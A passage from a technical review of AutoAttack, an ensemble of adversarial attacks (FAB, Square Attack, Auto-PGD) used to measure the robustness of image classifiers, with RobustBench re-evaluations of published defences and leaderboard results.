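2. Find the shortest move $\delta^{(k)}$ from $x^{(k)}$ to this hyperplane, and the shortest move $\delta_{\text{orig}}$ from the original image to it, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. Blend the two results, going 5% further than the hyperplane, and clip the pixel values:

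$$x^{(k+1)}=(1-\alpha)\big(x^{(k)}+1.05\,\delta^{(k)}\big)+\alpha\big(x+1.05\,\delta_{\text{orig}}\big)$$

4. If the network mislabels the new point, save it if it is the closest error so far. Then go 10% of the way back to the original image and continue from there.

The weight $\alpha$ in step 3 pulls the search towards the original image. It equals $\|\delta^{(k)}\|/(\|\delta^{(k)}\|+\|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|)$, capped at 0.1 because the linear approximation is only reliable near $x^{(k)}$ and the original image may be far away. Step 4 shortens the perturbation by a tenth each time the search crosses the boundary, so the search moves along the boundary while getting closer to the original. After the last iteration, the attack uses three extra forward passes to search for a closer misclassified point on the line between the best point and the original.

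The limits on pixel values in step 2 can change the step substantially. Take an image with two pixels, 0.9 and 0.5, where $g=-2$ and $\nabla g=(3,4)$, and measure distance in $\ell_\infty$. Without limits, raising both pixels by $2/(3+4)\approx0.29$ would reach the hyperplane. But the first pixel can rise by only 0.1, which adds 0.3 to $g$, so the second must rise by 0.425 to add the remaining 1.7. DeepFool, an earlier attack that also linearises the boundary, ignores the limits when computing the step and clips afterwards. Its step would end at 1 and 0.79, where the linear approximation still gives $g\approx-0.56$, short of the boundary.

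In this example, multiplying every logit by 10 changes the gap to −20 and its gradient to (30, 40). The distance to the hyperplane stays the same, so FAB takes the same steps. This protects it from the vanishing gradients that can stop an attack based on cross-entropy. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with an alternative to cross-entropy. PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9% with one step size and 2.5% with another. FAB gave 0.3% on the original network.

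They also compared FAB with PGD on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five radii each, giving both attacks 100 restarts and the same number of passes per run. Average robust accuracy in $\ell_\infty$ was 45.5% under FAB and 46.1% under PGD. The gap was much wider in $\ell_2$ (35.6% against 44.9%) and $\ell_1$ (29.5% against 49.5%), partly because of gradient masking that weakens PGD on one MNIST model. On a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy was about a point lower under PGD in both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, so FAB is not uniformly stronger. AutoAttack evaluates one radius at a time and doesn't need the smallest perturbation, so FAB is useful to the ensemble mainly because it can succeed where a loss-based search gets stuck.

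### Square Attack: random search without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a black-box attack that needs only the network's score for each class. It tries random changes to the input and keeps those that reduce the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
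2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the perturbation in the whole square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
3. Clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and run the network once.
4. Keep the change if the true class's lead has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.
5. Return to step 2 until the network mislabels the image or the queries run out.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ constraint, the attack keeps every pixel value at one end of its allowed range, except where clipping changes it. Successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbations usually lie at these extremes. The $\ell_2$ constraint limits the perturbation's total length across all pixels, so the attack removes the perturbation from one window and uses the freed length in another.

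The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Each square covers a share $p$ of the image, and the published schedule halves $p$ after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. AutoAttack starts from $p=0.8$ and keeps this schedule, which suits 10,000 queries, but stops at 5,000, so the last two halvings never happen. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the side of the square shrinks from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and then 4.

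Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small filter over the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it fills the filter's whole window. A 6 × 6 square fully covers 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, a 3 × 12 strip of the same area covers 10, and 36 scattered pixels may cover none. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked this reasoning by varying the design on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an undefended network and a radius of 0.05:

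| Shape of each change | Signs within a colour channel | Starting point | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | Same | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

All six versions eventually succeeded on every image, so the design affects only speed on this easy target. Speed matters more on a robust network, where the attack often runs out of queries before it succeeds.

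Square Attack did well on models with masked gradients. On the MNIST model with logit squeezing, PGD took 10,000 restarts to reduce robust accuracy to 5.0%, while one run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 2.6%. On an MNIST model attacked in $\ell_2$, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 2.4%, compared with 36.0% for PGD with 100 restarts. However, it was weaker than PGD on the CIFAR-10 model with logit squeezing, where it reduced robust accuracy to only 7.2%, compared with 1.7% for PGD with 100 restarts.

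Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the starting value of $p$ in these tests, using 0.05 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet, 0.3 for the logit-squeezing models and 0.8 for adversarially trained MNIST models. AutoAttack always starts from 0.8, so its version of Square Attack may not be the best one for a given model.

### The fixed settings

Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the documentation of their code, list the same standard version as their paper:

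| Order | Attack | Runs per input | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 | 100 iterations |
| 2 | Auto-PGD with DLR, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| 4 | Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The target classes are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, but on ImageNet they are nine out of 999. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if the predicted class is not the target.

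The user supplies only the model, the images, the norm and the radius. AutoAttack also fixes the constants inside each attack, although the attacks' inventors had sometimes varied them. For instance, the FAB experiments on the reduced ImageNet capped $\alpha$ at 0.05 and used an overshoot of 30%, but AutoAttack uses 0.1 and 5% on every dataset. The settings change with the norm only in the $\ell_1$ version, added to the code in March 2021, which gives the cross-entropy attack five restarts and uses five target classes for targeted Auto-PGD.

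AutoAttack uses at most about 9,700 queries on an input that survives all four attacks, counting three passes for each FAB iteration and two for each Auto-PGD iteration. Square Attack uses more than half of these queries. A larger budget can still lower the measured robust accuracy of an unusual model. For example, a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes. Its robust accuracy was 20.44% under the standard Square Attack, but Croce and Hein measured 8.0% on 500 images with 10,000 queries and ten restarts.

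### Why the targeted versions replaced the untargeted ones

AutoAttack originally used untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB. Croce and Hein switched to the targeted versions in August 2020 to handle datasets with many classes and to make the evaluation faster and more accurate. Earlier results labelled "AutoAttack" may therefore come from a different ensemble.

Untargeted FAB scales badly with the number of classes because it has to find the decision boundary nearest the current point. This requires the gradient of every logit with respect to every pixel value, a table with one row per class. The table has about 31,000 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. For an ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 resolution, it has about 150 million, which take up 600 megabytes in single precision for one image at one iteration. Targeted FAB needs only the gradient of $z_t-z_y$, whose size doesn't depend on the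 number of classes.

Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts of the same attack. Excluding MNIST models, the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for DLR and on 29 of 32 for FAB. The two versions of FAB tied on two of the remaining three models. Targeting usually lowered robust accuracy by one to four points for DLR and by less than one point for FAB.

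This comparison favours the targeted versions, because they get nine runs and the untargeted versions get five. But the extra runs can hardly explain the largest gains, which were about 12 points for DLR. Two of these gains came on feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, defences that Croce and Hein suspected of masking gradients. An untargeted run follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so it may never try the one that would have worked. Targeted runs try each wrong class in turn.

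On MNIST, by contrast, untargeted DLR was better than the targeted version on six of the nine models, and untargeted FAB was better on eight. Croce and Hein still chose the targeted versions because Square Attack, which is also in the ensemble, did at least as well as any of these attacks on all nine models and so makes up for their weaker results on MNIST.

They left cross-entropy untargeted because that version is in wide use and because it gave the best results on randomised defences.

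### Only the survivors go on

AutoAttack first runs the network on the unmodified images and drops those the network misclassifies, since they can't count as robust. The cross-entropy attack then runs on the rest. Each later attack receives only the images that all earlier attacks failed to break, and the evaluation ends early if no images remain. Robust accuracy is the number of images that no attack broke divided by the number of all test images, including those dropped at the start.

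Here is an invented example with ten images, of which the network mislabels image 10 without any attack:

| Attack | Images it would break if run alone | Robust accuracy alone | Images it receives | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | – | – | 90% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 1 to 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 4 to 9 | 4 | 50% |
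| FAB, targeted | 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 5 to 9 | None | 50% |
| Square Attack | 5 | 80% | 5 to 9 | 5 | 40% |

Robust accuracy is 60% under each of the two Auto-PGD attacks but 50% under both together, because each breaks some images that the other doesn't. It is also 60% under FAB, but adding FAB doesn't lower the combined accuracy, because FAB breaks the same images as targeted DLR. Whether an added attack will lower the combined accuracy can't be predicted from the individual accuracies.

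Averaging the four scores would give 65%, which is too high because five of the ten images have known adversarial examples and image 10 is misclassified even without an attack. An image is not robust if any attack succeeds on it, even if the others fail. Averaging can also raise the reported robustness when a useful attack is added. Square Attack raises the average from 60% to 65%, although it breaks an image that all the others missed. Reporting the lowest single score, 60%, would be more accurate but would still count images 4 and 5 as robust.

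The order of the attacks does not affect the joint score, apart from random variation between runs, because an image drops out if any attack breaks it. The order does affect the cost. AutoAttack starts with the cheapest attack, so easy images never reach the expensive ones. The filter has one drawback for anyone comparing the attacks, which is that a later attack's count covers only images that the earlier ones missed. The code therefore also has an option to run every attack on the full test set, and Croce and Hein reported both kinds of result. Four of their CIFAR-10 models show how differently the attacks can behave:

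| Defence | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | Average of the four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 46.7% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 48.8% | 26.93% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 33.0% | 0.26% |
| Largest activations only (Xiao and colleagues) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 43.0% | 18.50% |

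On the adversarially trained network, targeted DLR alone comes within a quarter of a point of the full ensemble. On the bilaterally trained network, targeted DLR and FAB have nearly equal scores, but the joint score is more than two points below either, so the attacks must break partly different images. FAB and Square Attack fail badly on the network with Jacobian regularisation, which Auto-PGD breaks almost completely. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, FAB breaks no images and Square Attack is clearly the best. Each of the four attacks is at least 11 points worse than the best one on some model in the table, so none of them is safe to use alone.

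### AutoAttack+ and the version for randomised models

The code also offers AutoAttack+, or "plus", a version that takes more compute. It adds untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB, each with five restarts, and gives the cross-entropy attack five restarts instead of one. Square Attack and the two targeted attacks stay the same. This restores the attacks that did better on MNIST, but the memory problem of untargeted FAB makes "plus" impractical for ImageNet.

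A randomised model can give the same image different labels on different passes. Athalye and colleagues attacked such models by averaging gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. If $t$ is a random transformation of the input and $f$ the classifier, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

The attack needs the gradient of the average output, on the left side, but cannot compute it directly. It can estimate the right side, an average of ordinary gradients, by repeating the forward and backward passes with fresh random draws. AutoAttack's version for randomised models, called "rand", averages 20 gradients of the loss at every step. If the draws are independent, this cuts the random error in the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Each iteration also takes 20 times as much computation,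 so 100 iterations take about 4,000 queries.

The "rand" version contains only untargeted Auto-PGD, with one run using cross-entropy and one using DLR. Croce and Hein left out FAB because it returns points on or very near the decision boundary, where a slight change in the model's random state can undo the error. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur. It beat DLR in all nine of their tests, which covered six randomised models. They also tested a modified Square Attack, not included in the current "rand" version, that kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. They reported its result for only one model, an ensemble of residual networks, where it gave a robust accuracy of 78.61%, compared with 48.81% for cross-entropy.

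*Less is more* (Melis, Scionis et al., 2025) ran the standard ensemble with and without expectation over transformation, and the success rate on three robust CIFAR-10 models changed by at most 0.3 points. This is weak evidence about the technique because those models are not randomised defences, and because the number of queries rose by less than 1%, whereas averaging 20 gradients would have made Auto-PGD take about 20 times as much computation.

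Averaging gradients gives the attack a better direction, but the evaluator still has to decide when a randomised model counts as broken. In *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the code, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that AutoAttack underperforms on such models because it judges each adversarial example from a single pass. Suppose the cross-entropy attack finds a perturbation that fools the model one time in five, and it happens to fool the model on the confirming pass. The filter then removes the image, so the DLR attack is never run on it, even if it would have found a perturbation that works nine times in ten. The printed score counts the image as fully broken, which understates the model's robustness, while retesting the saved perturbation would usually make the model look robust. The printed score for a randomised model can therefore be too low as well as too high.

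Croce and Hein avoided much of this problem by testing each attack's examples on five passes. For every image, they kept the example that fooled the model most often, and they reported the average accuracy on those examples over five passes. Users of the "rand" version should also retest the saved examples several times before reporting a robust accuracy.

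## Re-evaluation of published defences and the public leaderboard

A fixed ensemble is worth using only if it finds errors that defenders missed, even though defenders could tune attacks to their own models. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published models and compared the results with the robust accuracy reported in each defence's paper. RobustBench has since adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, and its leaderboard also records cases in which another attack reduced a model's accuracy further.

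### How Croce and Hein obtained the models

The study covers 49 deterministic models, 43 trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and six against $\ell_2$. Most come from papers at leading conferences. Croce and Hein used publicly available weights for 42 models. They received another four from the defences' authors and retrained the last three with the authors' code. Several other authors did not reply or could not provide a model or code, so the sample excludes defences that outsiders could not check.

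The evaluation ran the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. It used the full test sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1,000 images from ImageNet. Some defence papers had used only part of the test set, which makes small differences hard to interpret. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of one or two points on a single model may be due to chance. But chance would raise some figures and lower others, and almost all the gaps were in the same direction.

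Croce and Hein had already used 45 of these 49 models to choose between the targeted and untargeted attacks, so the models were not a completely fresh test for AutoAttack. The choice can hardly explain gaps of 20 or 30 points, but it may have improved the results slightly, so models published after 2020 are a cleaner test.

### Results for the 49 deterministic models

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper for 48 of the 49 models. The median reduction was 3.9 points, and about half of the reductions were between 2 and 7 points. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those. A minority of the defences lost most or all of their robustness.

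Four CIFAR-10 models, all attacked at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, show how much the outcomes differed:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Authors' robust accuracy | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
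| Qin and colleagues | 86.28% | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.84% |

Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled images to adversarial training. All three white-box attacks in the ensemble reduced the model's robust accuracy below the reported 62.5%, with FAB reducing it to 60.12% and targeted DLR to 59.54%. The original estimate was about three points too high, which is typical of the study, but the defence still had the highest robust accuracy of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at this radius.

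The second model uses the bilateral adversarial training of Wang and Zhang. Its published robust accuracy was at least 39 points too high. An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have thought the published figure was too low, because that attack alone gave a higher one.

Targeted DLR and FAB each reduced robust accuracy to 0% on the network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss. The published figure of 31.4% must have come from a stronger attack than the cross-entropy run in the table, but it was still far too high. A second network, trained with both the new loss and adversarial training, kept a robust accuracy of 43.48%, compared with a published figure of 55.0%.

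AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for every model except that of Qin and colleagues. For that model it gave 52.84%, compared with the published 52.81%, a difference of three images out of 10,000. Qin and colleagues had used an attack that needed far more computation. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower one is the better estimate.

The largest reduction was on MNIST, where the robust accuracy of a defence by Taghanaki and colleagues fell from 64.25% to 0.00%. Croce and Hein had to retrain this network, so differences between their copy and the original may explain part of the gap. The same caution applies to the network with Jacobian regularisation, whose robust accuracy fell from 15.5% to 0.26%. The other 11 reductions of more than 10 points were measured on publicly available weights.

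None of these large reductions was on an $\ell_2$ model. The five $\ell_2$ models for CIFAR-10 lost between 0.09 and 3.92 points, and the one for ImageNet lost 6.79.

### How the corrections changed the ranking

A reader choosing a defence by its published robust accuracy would often have chosen badly. The table ranks some of the 25 CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 8/255, first by the authors' figures and then by AutoAttack's:

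| Defence | Authors' figure | Rank by authors' figures | AutoAttack | Rank by AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
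| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

Four of the five highest published figures belonged to models that ended in 16th place or lower. Sixteen models had higher published figures than the 2018 adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but seven of them turned out to be less robust. A researcher who trusted the published figures would have greatly overestimated the progress made between 2018 and 2020 and credited much of it to the wrong ideas. Croce and Hein found that the most robust models all used variations or refinements of adversarial training, several with additional training data.

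### Which single attacks were reliable

The attacks' individual results show how much of this an evaluator with a single attack would have discovered. Croce and Hein measured an attack's worst failure by its largest gap to the best single attack on the same model:

| Attack | Models with a lower figure than the authors' (of 49) | Largest gap to the best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 | Under 12 points |
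| FAB, targeted | 39 | 59 points |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

The value for Square Attack is too low. The study's appendix includes an ensemble of networks that Pang and colleagues trained for diversity in 2019, without adversarial training. This model's robust accuracy was 88.55% under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted DLR, a gap of more than 88 points. Square Attack's worst failure was therefore about as bad as cross-entropy's.

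One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for fewer than half of the models. The original evaluations had usually been at least as strong as this run, so a better step size alone would not have exposed most of the overestimates. Square Attack gave a lower figure than the published one on all nine MNIST models but on only eight of the other 40.

Targeted DLR was clearly the most reliable single attack. Its worst result came on the network of Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by almost 12 points more, a gap that an evaluator running only targeted DLR would have missed.

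### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein also ran nine evaluations on six randomised CIFAR-10 models from three papers. One was an ensemble of residual networks by Wang and colleagues. Two were versions of ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The other three were versions of JEM, a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that also models how likely an image is. The attacks averaged over random draws, except on JEM, where randomness had little influence.

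| Model | Radius | Authors' figure | AutoAttack | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of residual networks | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% | 5.9 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |
| ME-Net without adversarial training | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% | 22.6 |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% | 37.7 |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% | 33.6 |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% | 13.4 |
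| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% | 24.6 |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% | 21.6 |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% | 8.2 |

The robust accuracy of the randomised defences fell in all nine cases, by more than 10 percentage points in seven and more than 25 in three. The reductions were typically much larger than for the deterministic models, but the nine cases come from three papers, which are too few to support a general claim about randomised defences.

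AutoAttack also narrowed the gap between two versions of the JEM defence. At a radius of 8/255, JEM-10's published robust accuracy was almost 28 percentage points higher than JEM-0's, but under AutoAttack the difference was less than four points. Most of the published gap arose because the original attacks were less effective against JEM-10.

Some of these numbers are rougher than those for deterministic models. Croce and Hein tested ME-Net on only 1,000 images because it is slow to run. Grathwohl and colleagues published their JEM results mainly as curves, so the "authors' figures" in those rows are estimates from the values in their tables. The adversarial examples for JEM-1 and JEM-10 came from an attack on JEM-0, and attacking the two models directly might have lowered their robust accuracy further.

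### How the leaderboard works

A single study becomes out of date as new defences appear, but Croce and colleagues describe problems with earlier attempts to keep a continuing record. The RobustML website was set up to collect claims about defences and outside evaluations of them, but it ran no standard attack and received too few evaluations. Another public leaderboard used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class. Its robust accuracies tended to be higher than even the defenders' own figures, which shows that an independent test can still overestimate robustness if the attack is weak.

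RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, on every model and accept stronger attack results from outsiders. To enter a defence, researchers must describe it in a public paper and share the trained weights with the maintainers, though they need not publish the weights. The maintainers may temporarily list a result the researchers computed themselves, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if no weights arrive. They exclude models that are randomised, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard attack is known to be reliable on these.

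On ImageNet, the maintainers use a fixed random sample of 5,000 images. They also fix the software versions, because different versions had changed ordinary accuracy on this sample by up to 0.16 points. The attacks' randomness has even less effect. When Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points, or about two images in 10,000. Repeating AutoAttack is therefore a good check on a submitted result, but it can't find adversarial examples that the ensemble misses every time.

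The leaderboard has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation, and ranks defences by it. The maintainers also mark a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks, since such a drop is a possible sign of gradient masking.

Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently outperforms it on many models with a similar amount of computation. In April 2026 AutoAttack was still the standard test.

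### How far other attacks have lowered the figures

An early version of RobustBench, from about late 2020, listed 46 CIFAR-10 models at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, with one robust accuracy for each. For five, including Qin and colleagues' model, it listed the authors' figure because AutoAttack's was slightly higher. It listed the best model at 65.87%, while AutoAttack gave 65.88%.

In 2021, AutoAttack's estimates for the top three models on the leaderboard were still very close to the lowest known robust accuracies: 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64%, compared with 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. The models' own authors obtained the lower figures by combining AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn.

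By April 2026 the same RobustBench leaderboard had grown to 99 entries, including one undefended network for comparison. The top model came from a study of how robustness grows with the size of the network and its training data. It had trained on 300 million additional synthetic images and had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Carmon and colleagues' model, which had led the 2020 study on CIFAR-10, ranked 36th.

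Of the 99 entries, 16 have a best known figure below AutoAttack's. In 11 of these the difference is at most 0.13 points, and all 11 come from three papers whose evaluations also used MultiTargeted. Those papers have 12 entries in total, so the extra attack lowered the figure almost every time, by an average of about 0.05 points. These 12 entries are probably a better guide to AutoAttack's error on ordinary adversarially trained networks than the many entries whose two columns agree, because the columns also agree if nobody has tried another attack.

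The other five differences are larger:

| Defence on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activations only (Xiao and colleagues) | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| MeanSparse, smaller model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 |
| MeanSparse, larger model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 |

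The larger MeanSparse model ranks second because another attack found more errors than AutoAttack did. On AutoAttack's figures alone, it would rank first, 1.57 points ahead of the current leader.

The CIFAR-100 leaderboard has a similar pattern. RobustBench lists a best known figure below AutoAttack's for four of the 38 entries. A MeanSparse model again has the largest gap, with 44.78% under AutoAttack and a best known figure of 42.25%. It too would have been first on AutoAttack's figures. The actual leader's figure fell from 42.67% to 42.66% under MALT, an attack that Melamed and colleagues published in 2024.

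### Additions that seemed to improve a robust network

MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE both start from a network that is already robust. MeanSparse inserts an operation that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their mean. Stable Neural ODE adds a block that solves a differential equation. The leaderboards also list the original networks, so we can compare each network's robust accuracy before and after the addition:

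| Addition | Original network, AutoAttack | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each case, the modified network's robust accuracy was one to five points higher than the original's under AutoAttack, but a better attack lowered it below the original's, so the apparent gain was no larger than AutoAttack's error on the modified network. The gains are therefore not evidence that the additions help. The results do not prove that the additions do harm either, since the original networks may not have faced equally strong attacks.

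The better attacks were fairly simple. For MeanSparse, evaluators ran Auto-PGD with both losses and replaced the inserted operation with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, the technique Athalye and colleagues used in 2018. For Stable Neural ODE, they used Auto-PGD to make adversarial examples on the original network and tested them on the modified one, which misclassified many of them. AutoAttack had not found these examples by attacking the modified network directly.

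The Square Attack rule did not help with MeanSparse, since RobustBench marks neither CIFAR-10 result as potentially unreliable. A black-box attack can reveal an unreliable result only if it finds errors that the white-box attacks missed, and these models are hard for Square Attack too.

AutoAttack's error is small compared with the overestimates of 2020, when several published figures were more than 30 points too high. But smaller errors matter more as the leading models' scores get closer. The top five CIFAR-10 models are within about three points of each other, and AutoAttack's error on the larger MeanSparse model was 2.18 points.

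### What the record can and cannot establish

When an attack lowers a model's robust accuracy figure, the earlier figure was too high, but the new one may still be too high as well. AutoAttack reduced the figure for the model of Xiao and colleagues from 52.4% to 18.50%, which was still at least 11 points too high. The number of published figures that AutoAttack has lowered is therefore good evidence that defenders' own tests were weak, but only indirect evidence that AutoAttack is strong.

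Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack gives no way to check how close its robust accuracy estimate is to the lowest that other attacks could reach. A high estimate may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak, and the ensemble's output does not show which.

The long-term record is somewhat reassuring. The 2020 study included 28 CIFAR-10 models at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 or 0.031, and 25 of them were still on the leaderboard in April 2026. By then RobustBench had recorded a lower figure for only one of the 25, the model of Xiao and colleagues. The evidence would be stronger if the leaderboard's "best known" column were complete. It lists 52.84% for the model of Qin and colleagues, although they had reported 52.81% and the website once displayed that figure. People also have little reason to keep attacking a defence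 that is no longer competitive.

A fixed public test creates another difficulty, because designers of new defences can run it as often as they like before they publish. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a robust network. None of them alters the true robust accuracy, but some make AutoAttack less effective. If the team keeps the change with the highest score, it will select the one that hinders the attack most and report an improvement in good faith. The defences in the 2020 study were at less risk because most were finished before AutoAttack existed. MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE came later and fit this pattern, although we can't tell from the scores how their designers chose them.

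Croce and colleagues call this problem overadaptation and invite adaptive attacks to remedy it. The project's position appears to have shifted. In 2020, RobustBench argued that robustness could be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks if the leaderboard excluded certain kinds of model. A later description of the RobustBench software treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and says the best known figure is what matters. MeanSparse supports the later view, because it met the leaderboard's restrictions but still needed an adaptive attack for an accurate estimate.

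Attacks can also overfit to a test. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers usually test new attacks on the same two adversarially trained networks, one by Mądry and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues. On the public list of attacks against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack led the second by only 0.03 points, and the second led the third by 0.04. Differences that small on one network are weak evidence of which attack will work best on an unfamiliar defence, so the leaderboard's collection of networks also serves as a broader test for attacks.

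Each leaderboard ranks defences at one radius, so even exact robust accuracies would not determine which defence is best. Seven entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, including the model of Xiao and colleagues, use 0.031 instead of 8/255, which makes attacks slightly harder. Larger changes of radius can change the ranking. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked the models with AutoAttack at radii around the RobustBench value. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under $\ell_2$, and on ImageNet all ten models moved by at least two places under $\ell_\infty$.

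## Cost measurements: what each attack adds and how defence papers compare

Testing one CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack can take 15 hours on a graphics processor. Most of that time goes to FAB and Square Attack, which break almost no further images on ordinary adversarially trained models. Evaluators who don't want to switch to a newer, faster attack therefore often shorten the test by dropping an attack, running fewer iterations or using fewer images. These shortcuts cause different kinds of error.

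### Iterations, queries and hours

Papers measure an attack's computation in iterations, queries or running time. The iteration count is the easiest to report, but it omits much of the computation. It usually leaves out restarts and target classes, and some attacks make more passes through the network per iteration than others.

The query count includes every forward and backward pass and weights them equally. A backward pass is usually slower, but the resulting error can be small. Melis and colleagues timed AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network, their figures work out at about 0.39 milliseconds per query for targeted Auto-PGD and 0.35 for Square Attack, which makes only forward passes.

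Running time also depends on the network and the hardware. In the same study, AutoAttack needed almost the same number of queries per image for a small residual network (5,792) as for a large vision transformer (5,755), but the evaluation took 9 minutes for the residual network and 101 minutes for the transformer. It is therefore better to compare attacks by query count, and to use running time when deciding whether an evaluation is practical.

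### Why robust models cost more to test

AutoAttack's ceiling of about 9,700 queries applies only to images that survive every attack, so the average cost depends on how many images reach each stage. For the WideResNet-28-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, we can predict it from the settings and compare it with the measurements:

| Attack | Ceiling per image | Share of images that reach it | Predicted average | Measured average |
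|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 200 | Up to 100% | Up to 200 | 196 |
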